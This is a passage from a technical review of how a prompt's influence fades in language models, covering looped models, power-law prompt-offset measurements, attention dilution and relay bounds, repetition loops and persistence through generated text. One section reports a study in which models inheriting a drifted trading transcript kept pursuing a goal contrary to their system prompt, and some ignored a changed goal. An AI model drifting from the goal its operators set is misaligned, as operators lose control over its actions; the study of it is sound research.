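Individual loops can still stretch a difference in a model that converges overall. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a direction along which differences grow in the middle loops for 9 of 64 chains that Huginn generated. This is compatible with overall convergence because later loops can shrink those differences.

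If a looped model's hidden states converge, running extra loops should do little harm to its performance. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* reports that performance often peaks at some number of loops and then collapses. Its training method adjusts the loop's Jacobian so that the hidden states approach stable fixed points.

The most accurate models don't always converge, though. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (Tomihari and Karakida, 2025) trained looped attention layers to solve Sudoku puzzles. The largest exponent of the successful models was slightly positive, at about 0.1 per loop, which would make a small difference grow about fivefold over the 16 loops used in training. Models designed to settle had negative exponents and lower accuracy. The exponents were similar in tests on images and language modelling. Normalisation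 lowered the largest exponent, in line with its role in ordinary transformers. But these models had no feed-forward blocks, no information about token order, and no mask to stop tokens from reading later ones, so the exponents may not carry over to models that generate text.

### Settling over loops is not forgetting over tokens

Huginn's convergence may look like rapid forgetting, but what the loop forgets is its own starting state. In the design studied in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026), the model feeds the encoded input back in at every loop, and that input stays constant throughout. A version with a single number shows the consequence:

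new h = 0.5 × old h + e

Here e is the encoded input. The difference between two starting values of h halves at every loop, so the exponent is −0.69, and less than a billionth of the difference remains after 32 loops. But h settles at 2e, so a difference in e doubles. If one prompt gives e = 1 and another gives e = 1.1, the runs settle at 2 and 2.2. With 0.9 in place of 0.5, h settles more slowly and the difference in e grows tenfold.

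The instruction is part of the input that drives the system when the exponent is computed over loops, but part of the starting state when it is computed over tokens. A negative exponent means that the effect of the starting state fades while the effect of the input remains, so it implies that the instruction's effect persists over loops but fades over tokens.

How long the instruction lasts depends on how much of it still reaches the current token. Suppose its contribution to e falls from 0.1 at token 100 to 0.001 at token 10,000. The settled difference then falls from 0.2 to 0.002, although the loop's exponent is −0.69 at both tokens. Ouro's mild chaos doesn't show how long the instruction lasts either. It means that small differences grow over the loops, but the instruction may no longer be causing any difference that could grow.

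### What could serve as the state over tokens

Farid writes that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of text generation in a language model, and expects the QR algorithm to be feasible for small models the size of GPT-2. *Chaos in reason* fitted growth rates to the differences between pairs of generated texts, but the fits were poor because the differences grew in jumps. The measured exponent would depend on what counts as the state.

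The most complete choice of state is everything the model can read, which means the whole cache or, in Farid's definition, the whole text so far. At each step the cache's Jacobian copies the old entries and adds rows for the new ones, so a difference in the cache can never shrink. Suppose an instruction makes a difference of length 1 in its own cache entries and 0.1 in those of every later token. After 10,000 tokens the total difference has length √(1 + 10,000 × 0.1²), or about 10, which gives a finite-time exponent of about 0.0002. If the later tokens showed no difference, the exponent would be exactly zero. The exponent is therefore almost the same whether the instruction affects every new token or none of them.

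A fixed window keeps the state from growing. *Chaos in reason* defines the state as the last L hidden states, where each step drops the oldest and adds the newest. The paper compares language models to delay systems, whose next state depends on a stretch of their past. Here is an example with a window of two and one number per hidden state:

h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + 0.4 h(t−1)

Each number leaves the window after two steps, but part of its effect remains in the later numbers. The Jacobian's largest eigenvalue is 0.93, so the exponent is about −0.07 and the half-life is about 10 tokens, five times the length of the window.

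The answer depends on the window size, however. In one experiment, the researchers ran a model on a prompt and on a copy with slightly changed embeddings, while limiting how far back attention could reach. With a reach of one token, the change couldn't spread. With slightly longer windows, the two runs chose different tokens almost at once. With intermediate windows, the prompt dropped out of reach while both runs were still choosing the same tokens, and they never diverged. With long windows, they diverged after a delay. A model with full attention drops nothing until its context is full, so an exponent computed with a shorter window describes a different model, while a window as long as the context brings back the growing state.

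The remaining choice is to track only how the current hidden state responds to the prompt, without requiring a complete state. For small changes to the prompt, this response is the matrix R(t) of derivatives of token *t*'s hidden state with respect to the prompt's embeddings. R(t) has the same dimensions at every token and leaves out the copied cache entries that keep the full state's exponent from falling below zero. A whole instruction may be too large a change for derivatives to describe, in which case the equivalent is the prompt offset that Xiang measures.

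Each new token can attend directly to the prompt's cache entries, so R(t + 1) depends on more than R(t), and R(t) is not a product of one-token Jacobians. Oseledets' theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the response needn't shrink by a steady fraction per token. Xiang, for example, found a power-law decline. If the response falls as 1/t, the finite-time exponent is −0.046 after 100 tokens and −0.0009 after 10,000, but one can still read the persistence horizon directly from the measured curve.

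## How fast does a prompt fade from a transformer's hidden states?

Xiang tracked the prompt offset, the difference in hidden states after two different prompts, along a shared human-written text in five small language models. The offset shrank roughly as a power of the distance from the prompt, so it faded more and more slowly as the text went on.

### The prompt-offset experiments

Three of the models are Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and the other two are Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The main tests used 400 pairs of prompts, most of them around 30 tokens long. In 100 pairs the prompts differed by one word, 100 pairs were paraphrases, 100 were an English sentence and its French translation, and 100 were unrelated sentences. Eight passages from Wikipedia followed each pair, and the measurements ran to 1,024 tokens after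 the prompt in Pythia and 2,048 in Qwen. The 410-million-parameter model was used only in a smaller test with twenty handwritten scenes, which gave similar results.

The text after a prompt also changes the hidden state, so the size of the offset alone doesn't show whether the prompt can be recovered. Xiang therefore measured the part of the offset that stays the same whichever passage follows. For each number in the hidden state, the calculation estimates the square of the average offset over the eight passages and divides it by the variance that the passages themselves cause. It estimates the square by multiplying offsets from different passages, because squaring an average of eight noisy values gives a positive result even if the true average is zero. The signal is the mean of these ratios over all the numbers. The variance between passages hardly changed with distance, except in the untrained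 Qwen model, so the decline of the signal alone determines how quickly the prompt becomes unreadable.

If the offset shrinks as t^(−a), the signal shrinks as t^(−2a), because it is a squared quantity. With a = 0.6, moving ten times further from the prompt leaves 25% of the offset and 6% of the signal. These are the fitted values of a, averaged over the four kinds of prompt pair:

| Model | First layer | Layer 6, 7 or 8 | Last layer measured |
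|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first few layers, a is about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the prompt fade faster. Slower fading doesn't give an untrained model a better memory, because it hasn't learned to use what remains of the prompt. Untrained models' forgetting curves follow a similar power law even though these models have seen no data. This rules out the explanation that models copy the law from natural text, where words also become less related roughly as a power of the distance between them.

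The rate barely depends on how different the two prompts are. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent a was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for a one-word change. Paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, at 0.59. A bigger difference between prompts mainly makes the initial offset larger. Under a power law with a = 0.6, an offset ten times larger takes about 46 times as long to fall to a given threshold, whereas under exponential decay it would take only 3.3 half-lives longer.

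The signal excludes any trace whose direction depends on the text that follows. When Xiang squared the offsets before averaging them, which keeps such traces, a fell from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57 in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-160m. Part of the measured fading is therefore a change of direction, and a decoder that checks for one fixed pattern would stop detecting the prompt while some of its trace remained.

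The text also affects how fast the prompt fades. Shuffling the sentences of the Wikipedia passages lowered a by 0.09 to 0.18 in the deeper layers of trained Pythia-1b but made no difference in untrained Pythia-160m. Coherent text may give a trained model more relevant recent material to attend to, which would leave less attention for the prompt, but nobody has tested this.

In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the fading slowed near the end of the measured range. Between the last two windows, which end at tokens 1,024 and 2,048, the local value of a was only 0.23 to 0.57. In the first layer, Xiang traced the slowdown to attention on the prompt, which swings about 30% above and below a 1/t curve as the distance grows. These swings probably come from how the model encodes distance between tokens. Extrapolating a single fitted exponent to 20,000 tokens is therefore risky.

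### Dilution and relay

If a model attended equally to every token, a prompt of P tokens would receive P/(P + t) of the attention after *t* further tokens. For a 30-token prompt, this share is 23% after 100 tokens, 2.9% after 1,000 and 0.3% after 10,000. Xiang calls this dilution. Once *t* is much larger than P, the share falls as 1/t, which corresponds to a = 1.

Dilution explains all of the fading in the first layer. The tokens after the prompt enter this layer with the same embeddings in both runs, so a difference can only come from attending to the prompt itself. Untrained networks attend almost uniformly, and fitting the formula to the first-layer curve of untrained Pythia-1b gives a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, compared with the actual average of 25.7. The fitted a of 0.73 is below 1 because the early measurements were taken at distances not much larger than P.

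From the second layer on, a token can also read later tokens that have already absorbed something from the prompt. This is relay. A simplified model shows how it slows the fading. Suppose attention is uniform, every layer adds the average of what it reads to each token, and the two prompts differ by 1 at every prompt token. Writing δ(ℓ, t) for the offset after layer ℓ at the *t*-th token, we get

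δ(ℓ, t) = δ(ℓ−1, t) + [P + δ(ℓ−1, 1) + … + δ(ℓ−1, t)] / (P + t)

The first term is what the token already carried. In the bracket, P is the contribution of the prompt tokens, and the rest is the contribution of the tokens in between. For P = 30, the offset after two layers is:

| Tokens since the prompt | From reading the prompt | From relay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.34 |
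| 300 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 0.065 |

Between tokens 300 and 3,000, the direct part falls about ninefold and the relayed part less than fivefold. The relayed part fades more slowly because more and more tokens carry a trace of the prompt, although each new one carries less. Each additional layer adds another round of relay, which explains why *a* falls with depth in untrained networks.

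Xiang solved this model exactly with a separate strength for each layer and fitted it to untrained Pythia-1b. The model closely reproduced the curves of all fifteen layers (R² of at least 0.992). It doesn't fit the first layers of untrained Qwen, probably because a nonlinear block there acts on the output attention has just produced. No comparable model exists for trained networks.

### A bound for real transformers

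A real transformer doesn't attend uniformly, but the same reasoning gives an upper limit. Xiang proves that, for every layer,

δ(ℓ, t) ≤ K₁ δ(ℓ−1, t) + K₂ × [δ(ℓ−1, 1) + … + δ(ℓ−1, t)] / t + K₃ P / t

The three terms are the offset the token already had, the average offset of the tokens since the prompt, and the prompt's direct contribution. K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants that depend on the weights.

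The proof first bounds the attention scores. Normalisation gives every hidden state the same length before attention compares queries with keys, so each score lies between −B and B, where the weights determine B. An attention weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all *n* visible tokens. The numerator is at most e^B and the sum is at least n e^(−B), so no token can receive more than e^(2B)/n. The prompt's P tokens together therefore receive at most P e^(2B)/t, which leads to the last term of the bound. The middle term also includes an indirect effect, because the offset changes the keys of the tokens in between and so changes how much attention they receive.

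Applying the inequality layer by layer gives the shape of the decay:

1. Before the first layer the offset is zero at every token after the prompt. After it, only the last term remains, so the offset is at most a constant times P/t.
2. The second layer averages those offsets. The average of 1/1, 1/2, …, 1/t is about (ln t)/t, so relay adds one factor of ln t.
3. The third layer averages values of (ln t)/t, which adds another factor of ln t, and so on up to the last layer.

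For a model with L layers, the result is

δ(L, t) ≤ C P (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

The offset shrinks at least as fast as P(log t)^(L−1)/t, up to a constant. With uniform attention, the offset has L−1 factors of ln t, so they can't be removed from the bound. A similar bound holds for the total variation distance between the next-token probabilities. It covers only one token at a time, after the same text, so a prompt's language, for example, can still persist in text that the model generates.

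The proof assumes that, apart from the initial embeddings, no hidden state is close to zero when it enters a normalisation step, because dividing by a tiny length would magnify the offset. In Xiang's tests on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, this assumption held, but only by a small margin in one block of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The theorem doesn't cover sliding-window attention or designs that scale up attention scores as the context grows. Such scaling could let a prompt last longer.

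For trained models, the constant makes the bound useless at any practical length. The bound becomes informative only when *t* is much larger than P e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores that one token assigns. In Pythia-160m, the median gap was about 2 before training and 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 after training, and it was far larger in deep layers. With a gap of 17 and a 30-token prompt, P e^Δ is about 700 million tokens. Because of the logarithms, the bound for a 12-layer model would still be about 10¹¹ at token 1,000 even if C and P were both 1.

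So the theorem is compatible with an instruction that stays in force for a whole context window. If one token of the instruction scores 15 higher than each of a million other tokens, it still receives 77% of the attention. Because scores have a fixed limit, a long enough context will eventually dilute that share to almost nothing, but the length required can be far beyond the longest context anyone uses. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are measurements that the theorem neither predicts nor contradicts.

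### Direct and relayed influence in a trained model

What attention writes to a hidden state is a sum over the tokens it reads, so it splits exactly into a part from the prompt and a part from the tokens since. Xiang computed both parts at three stages of Pythia-160m's training. In layer 11, they faded as follows:

| Stage of training | a, whole offset | a, direct part | a, relayed part | Relay's share at the end of the text |
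|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 97% |
| Step 512 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 88% |
| Step 143,000 (final) | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 53% |

Before training, the relayed part hardly fades and accounts for nearly the whole offset. By step 512, about a billion tokens in, both parts fade faster. Xiang concludes that training suppresses relay.

The final row is harder to interpret because the whole offset fades faster than either of its parts. This can happen when the parts point in opposite directions. If the direct part is 3.0 and the relayed part is −1.0, the total is 2.0. At ten times the distance, exponents of 0.4 and 0.2 would reduce the parts to 1.19 and −0.63. The total would then be 0.56, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.55. In the trained model, the parts did partly cancel at late times, so cancellation accounts for at least part of the final model's fast fading.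 The relayed part by itself fades more slowly than it did at step 512.

The timing of the change rules out attention sinks as the cause. Trained transformers often put a lot of attention on the first token, whatever it is. This pattern, called an attention sink, could in principle draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. But in layer 11, a increased from 0.41 at step 128 to 0.68 at step 512, while the first token still received at most 0.3% of the attention in the layers measured until step 1,000. When a increased, attention also became much less uniform in every measured layer but the first.

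The attention weight on the prompt predicted how fast the offset faded only around training steps 512 to 1,000, so it would have been a poor substitute for this analysis. Early in training, it doesn't count prompt information that reaches later tokens indirectly, through the tokens in between. Late in training, most of the weight goes to attention sinks and punctuation inside the prompt, which carry no information specific to that prompt.

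### Boosting attention to the prompt

To test whether the loss of attention causes the fading, Xiang added

s × ln(n/P)

to the score of every prompt token except the first, where *n* is the number of tokens visible at that point and *s* sets the strength. Adding ln(n/P) to a score multiplies that token's weight by n/P before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With s = 1 and otherwise uniform attention, a prompt would keep about half of the attention however long the text became.

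At full strength, the boost reduced *a* in layer 11 from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained model and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained one. Adjusting the strength separately for each attention head in the trained model made *a* slightly negative, so the prompt's trace grew with distance, but raised perplexity by at least 140%.

Any change this large might flatten the curve just by disrupting the model. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch of text right after the prompt. In layer 11 of the trained model the results were:

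| Strength *s* | a, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | a, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 7.1% | 0.59 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

The placebo slows the fading a little, as we'd expect from relay, because the tokens right after the prompt already carry some of its trace. But boosting the prompt at s = 0.75 slows the fading much more than the full placebo does and disrupts the model less, so disruption can't account for the effect. The perplexity increase might be smaller in ordinary use, because the Wikipedia passages had nothing to do with the prompts and attending to an irrelevant prompt makes prediction worse. A mild boost also made small chat models stick to a French-only instruction more often.

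The result supports a slightly weaker claim than Xiang's interpretation that dilution is necessary for the fading. A prompt can lose attention because attention is spread over more tokens or because trained heads give more weight to recent text, and extra weight on the prompt would offset either cause. Dilution alone is enough to cause fading in untrained networks. In trained ones, the jump in *a* came just as attention stopped being uniform, so learned attention patterns probably also contribute.

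### Why the Lyapunov exponent is zero

Under a power law, the local decay rate shrinks as the token position t increases. If the offset is proportional to t^(−a), its logarithm changes by −a/t per token. With a = 0.6, the change is −0.006 at token 100, −0.0006 at token 1,000 and −0.00006 at token 10,000. The rate approaches zero, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero.

The exponent would be zero for any value of a. An offset that fades with a = 0.7 therefore has the same exponent as one that fades with a = 0.2 or one that never fades. Yet between tokens 100 and 1,000, the first loses 80% of its size and the last loses nothing. A state-space layer whose decay factors stay below 1 by a fixed margin has a negative exponent, so the horizon formula can work there.

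A finite-time exponent isn't zero, but using it for prediction gives a horizon that is far too short. Suppose we measure the rate at token 100 and assume that it stays constant:

| Token | Left under the power law | Left if the rate at token 100 continued |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 484 | 39% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 4,642 | 10% | about a trillionth |

The tenfold fall occurs at about token 480 under the exponential forecast and near token 4,640 under the power law. Both figures would be ten times larger if the measurement started at token 1,000 instead.

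The remedy is to measure decay per doubling of the distance instead of per token. With a = 0.6, each doubling leaves 66% of the offset. If the offset is d₀ at token t₀, it reaches a threshold ε at

t = t₀ × (d₀/ε)^(1/a)

This replaces the logarithm in the exponential formula with a power, so the horizon is more sensitive to small errors in a. For a tenfold fall from token 100, the horizon is about 2,700 tokens if a is 0.7 and 6,600 if it is 0.55. For a hundredfold fall, the same values give 72,000 and 433,000. Both horizons are far outside the measured range, and the Qwen results suggest that a may not stay constant there.

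Exponential and power-law decay are also hard to tell apart over a short enough range. Marklová and colleagues assumed an exponential with a floor when they fitted the effect of a prompt on the first 100 tokens of a poem, but a power law can also fall quickly at first and then seem to level off. When they changed the wording of the prompts, the fitted half-life of the fading part ranged from about 12 to 77 tokens across twelve pairs of prompts for the same model. A constant of the model should not vary that much, so these half-lives are better read as descriptions of the first 100 tokens than as memory times.

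### Over-squashing and the advantage of early tokens

Before these measurements, *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) bounded how sensitive a transformer's final hidden state is to each input token. Over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks, is the loss of information when many signals have to pass through a narrow point, which in a transformer is the last token's hidden state.

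Their bound adds up all the paths through which a token's information can reach the last position. At each layer, a path either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. Its weight is the product of the attention weights along it, with 1 added to the attention weight wherever it stays, to account for the residual connection. In a three-layer model reading five tokens, the first token has 15 paths to the end and the fifth has only one. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025), a paper on text embeddings, writes the same sum as one entry in a product of matrices, one per layer, much like a product of Jacobians across layers.

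The bound treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how a token affects where the model attends. It is also only an upper limit, so having more paths doesn't guarantee more influence. Barbero and colleagues used the bound to explain why Gemini 1.5 was better at copying the first digit of a long sequence than the last.

This may seem to contradict the finding that prompts fade, but the two results compare different things. The path bound compares tokens at different positions in one text, whereas the prompt offset follows the same prompt as the text grows. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the sum for uniform attention. Without residual connections, the influence of token *j* on the last of *n* tokens after L layers is approximately

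(1/n) × (ln(n/j))^(L−1) / (L−1)!

These are the same L−1 logarithms as in the relay model. For two layers and a 2,000-token text, token 20 has 6.6 times the influence of token 1,000. If the text grows to 20,000 tokens, token 20's influence falls almost sevenfold. An instruction at the top can therefore have more influence than a sentence in the middle and still fade as the conversation continues.

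Residual connections add a strong peak at the last token, which makes the sensitivity curve U-shaped. Chowdhury found this shape in Qwen2-0.5B with 2,048 tokens, both before and after training. The ratio of the highest to the lowest sensitivity was about 100 before training and 1,000 after.

The same shape appears in much larger models. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how small changes in each earlier token affect the probability of the predicted next token in ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. In texts of 256 tokens, early and recent tokens often had more influence than those in between. A theoretical model that combined attention with residual connections, using the balance between them measured at each layer, matched the measured influence curves far better than one with attention alone. This supports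 the mechanism at scale, but it doesn't give a forgetting rate, because the curves compare positions at one text length. Some of the early peak may come from attention sinks, which aren't evidence that the model retains the meaning of the early tokens.

Barbero and colleagues found that rounding can also make a trace disappear. They proved that some pairs of sequences produce ever closer final hidden states as they get longer. In Gemma 7B, they compared two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other, and the difference between the final hidden states approached the limit of machine precision at a length of about 50. Repeated digits are an extreme case, and more varied text delayed the collapse. Still, Xiang ran every model in 32-bit arithmetic, while most deployed models use 16 bits or fewer, so rounding in deployed models could hide a faint trace that Xiang's experiments would detect.

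### How far the measurements reach

The exponents come from one author's experiments on models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and texts of about 2,000 tokens. Nobody appears to have replicated them or measured the prompt offset in a larger model. Every model in the offset measurements had only been pretrained, so the exponents don't cover chat models. Training on conversations could teach a model to keep attending to its system prompt, which might change *a* considerably.

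The closest test on larger models is the poem experiment, which used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, both instruction-tuned, were the only models in which the prompt's effect stayed larger than the effect of mere rewording. A simple power law decays toward zero, so it could not describe an effect that stayed above that level permanently, but 100 tokens are too few to tell whether this one does.

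Dilution may not be the main reason a model fails to use early information. If it were, any kind of filler should do similar harm. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that in long-context retrieval, most of the loss that grows with length comes from statements that compete with the right one. For a system prompt, 10,000 tokens of unrelated text may therefore do less damage than a few sentences of conflicting instructions.

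The offset experiments also used ordinary sentences as prompts, such as one about rain in Paris, rather than instructions, and the passages that followed didn't depend on them. A rule such as "answer only in French" applies to every word of a reply, so a trained model might give it a much higher attention score than a remark about the weather. Repeating the experiments with pairs of conflicting rules, and with a conversation in which those rules matter instead of the Wikipedia passages, would show whether instructions fade at the same rate.

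## Can generated text carry an instruction after the hidden states have lost it?

An instruction can keep influencing a model through text it has already shaped, because the model's output becomes part of its input. For example, a page of French is a cue to write more French, even if someone deletes the instruction to use French.

An invented model with almost no memory shows how long this can last. It reads only the previous sentence. After a French sentence it writes another French one with probability 0.99, and after an English sentence it stays in English with probability 0.999. Suppose one run starts in French and another in English. After *n* more sentences, the difference between their chances of writing French is

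(0.99 + 0.999 − 1)ⁿ = 0.989ⁿ

This difference takes 63 sentences to halve, and a third of it remains after 100. But if both runs read the same text instead, their predictions become identical after one shared sentence. The first sentence therefore affects the model's behaviour for more than 100 sentences, although the model's memory of it lasts only one step.

### The prompt's effect when the text is fixed

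Xiang proves a weaker version of this for real transformers. If the same history, meaning the text since the prompt, follows two different prompts, the total variation distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities is at most ε(t), which shrinks roughly as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof combines the bound on the prompt offset with a limit on the factor by which the model's output step can enlarge a small offset. The result holds for every history, including text that the model wrote itself.

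To cover several tokens at once, we can draw the tokens of both runs together so that they agree as often as their probabilities allow. The chance that the runs first disagree at token *s* is at most ε(s), so the chance that they disagree anywhere in a passage is at most the sum of ε over that passage. If ε(t) is exactly 1/t, the sum over the 100 tokens from token 1,000 is about 0.095, so the two runs can produce identical text more than 90% of the time. Over the 9,000 tokens from token 1,000, the sum is 2.3, and the bound no longer rules anything out because a probability can't exceed 1.

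The sum grows without limit, so the proof doesn't exclude a large cumulative influence that bypasses the text, a gap Xiang warns about. It also doesn't show that such an influence exists. A rule that lowers the chance of naming a competitor by 0.0001 at each token would barely change any single prediction, so a persistence horizon based on single tokens would miss it, yet the rule would prevent one mention per 10,000 tokens on average. The bound is uninformative for trained models at practical lengths, so only experiments can show how much of a prompt's late influence the text carries.

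### What survives in free generation

Xiang had two small models generate text freely and tested whether a classifier could identify, from the text alone, which of two prompts had started it. The test used three handwritten scenes and 32 samples per prompt. The classifier used how often each token occurred in a short window (32 tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 8 for Pythia-160M), but not the order of the tokens.

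One-word changes, paraphrases and changes of genre became undecodable, but the classifier could still detect a change of language after 512 tokens. It identified the right prompt with an accuracy of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.84 for Pythia, where guessing gives 0.5. In a control that split one prompt's samples at random, 95% of the scores were below about 0.6.

In each scene, between 4 and 11 of the 32 Qwen samples also switched language, mostly to Chinese, which Xiang describes as the model's dominant mode. Runs of the invented model similarly end up mostly in English, the language it is less likely to leave.

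The language of a prompt lasts longer in generated text than a one-word detail does, even though both fade from Pythia's hidden states at similar rates after a shared continuation. A prompt in French makes the first generated words more likely to be French, and every later word then follows French text, so the output can stay French after the prompt's own effect on the hidden states has faded. A remark about rain, by contrast, may never come up again in the text.

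The experiment supports the claim about language better than the claim that everything else disappears. A text's language is easy to identify from token counts, but a plot detail or genre could survive in the word order or outside an eight-token window.

### Transcripts that preserve a failure

Text may also keep a model from following its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed the model in the system prompt to maximise profit and ignore emissions, while using news items and stakeholder messages to push it towards greener companies. When the budget is fully invested, the drift score is the share held in stocks that serve the rival goal, so 0 means full compliance and 1 means complete drift.

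GPT-4o-mini drifted over 30 steps, while the newer models, all from 2025, showed little or no drift. The researchers then had the newer models continue the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted in their own runs, continued the drift and usually increased it. Models that reason before they answer resisted better, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently pursued the right goal fully.

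These models inherited a portfolio as well as a text, and the score counts stocks bought earlier. In a related test, the system prompt told the model to cut emissions first and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and part of the second before a newer model took over. In the longer version, most of the newer models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones they already held. Some of the measured drift therefore comes from failing to undo earlier decisions, even though the model's new decisions follow the right goal.

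A goal-reversal test comes closer to isolating the transcript's effect. A model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt, at the top of the context, to low emissions without announcing the change, and ran ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, and the reasoning version of Claude usually did too.

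The original instruction was no longer in the prompt, so it could affect the models only through the transcript and the portfolio. For the two models that didn't switch, text generated under the old instruction influenced behavior more than the new instruction in the system prompt did. Stakeholders also pressed for profit in their second-phase messages, which may have contributed.

Obeying the system prompt in a direct conflict didn't predict resistance to a drifted transcript. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than the Gemini models did, yet it was among the models most prone to inheriting drift. Inherited drift also depended on the task. In a second simulation, where models ordered patients in an emergency-room queue, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over a drifted transcript. Menon and colleagues suggest that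 sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than trading stocks.

### Repetition loops

A repetition loop is the extreme case of text that sustains itself. When a program always picks the most likely token, small models often end up repeating a passage until they reach the length limit. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts this way for 320 tokens. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, and half of GPT-2's loops were 23 tokens or longer.

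Random sampling can break a loop. The model gives each token a score, called a logit, and the program picks a token with probability proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. If the loop's next token scores Δ higher than its only serious competitor, the chance of leaving the loop at that point is

1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

At low temperatures this is close to e^(−Δ/T), the form of the Arrhenius law for how often molecules cross an energy barrier. Farid proves that the smallest gap in the loop dominates the escape rate as T approaches zero. Gaps estimated from the escape rates were typically within 6% or 7% of the measured gaps. This is unsurprising, because the law follows almost directly from the sampling rule.

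The more informative result is that the gap grows. Each cycle adds another copy of the passage to the context, and the model becomes more confident that the next copy will follow. The table gives GPT-2's median smallest gap, with escape chances calculated from the formula for a single competitor:

| Cycle of the loop | Smallest gap | Chance of leaving there, T = 0.5 | Chance of leaving there, T = 1 |
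|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.07% | 2.6% |

In the measured loops the gap levelled off, so every run would eventually leave the loop at any temperature above zero, though possibly after a very long time. With a gap of 3.63 and one competitor, half the runs would leave within 16 cycles at a temperature of about 1.16, and within 256 cycles at 0.61. If the gap instead kept rising by a fixed amount per cycle, some runs would never leave, whatever the temperature.

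The context stores the attractor here, whereas in the recurrent networks described earlier it was a set of states inside the network. Farid tried raising the temperature when a loop began, rolling the text back to the loop's start, and adjusting the temperature by feedback. All three removed exact loops, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a related problem with maths questions when run below its recommended temperature of 0.6. It went over the same step until it ran out of tokens.

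### A thousand copies of one assertion

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether enough repetition could push a model to any answer, as loops might suggest. Each prompt contained a question, one assertion repeated up to 1,000 times, and a final cue to answer.

They prove that the hidden state at the cue converges as the number of copies grows. Attention takes a weighted average over the copies, and one more copy hardly changes an average over a thousand. Copies far into the repeated stretch also have nearly the same hidden states, so the same argument applies at each later layer. The next-token probabilities therefore converge too. The proof assumes bounded hidden states, an unlimited context, and rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens by rotating their queries and keys.

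In six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the probabilities did level off. Some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many copies, and some never. Hu and colleagues also estimated the limiting gap between the scores of the asserted answer and the original one. The sign of this estimate correctly indicated whether the answer had changed in about 80% to 86% of cases, averaged over the models. But they computed the estimate from hidden states at the same number of copies, so this result doesn't show that one can forecast the outcome of a long prompt from a short one.

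A loop is also a repeated block of text, so this convergence can explain why the gaps level off in Pythia, which uses rotary encoding. The proof doesn't cover GPT-2, which encodes positions differently. The convergence also implies that repeating a reminder has a limited effect, however many copies the prompt contains.

Hu and colleagues describe the settled state as dependent on the question. But the question is a prompt of fixed length, so where the conditions of Xiang's bound hold, the question's effect must vanish as the number of copies of the assertion grows. In the limit, two questions can lead to different states only if the repeated assertion or the final cue also differs. An answer that persists through 1,000 copies shows that a question can keep its effect over a long context, but not that it would do so over an infinite one.

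### Measuring the two routes separately

A third run can separate the instruction's direct effect from its effect through the text the model has already generated. The model writes with the instruction in place, then the experimenter deletes the instruction, keeps the transcript, and measures compliance in the next response again. The drop in compliance is the direct effect. The remaining difference from a run in which the model never had the instruction and wrote its own transcript is the effect of the text.

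The first row below reuses the invented figures for "answer in French". The second uses new invented figures for "never reveal a customer's address", measured when a user first asks for the address.

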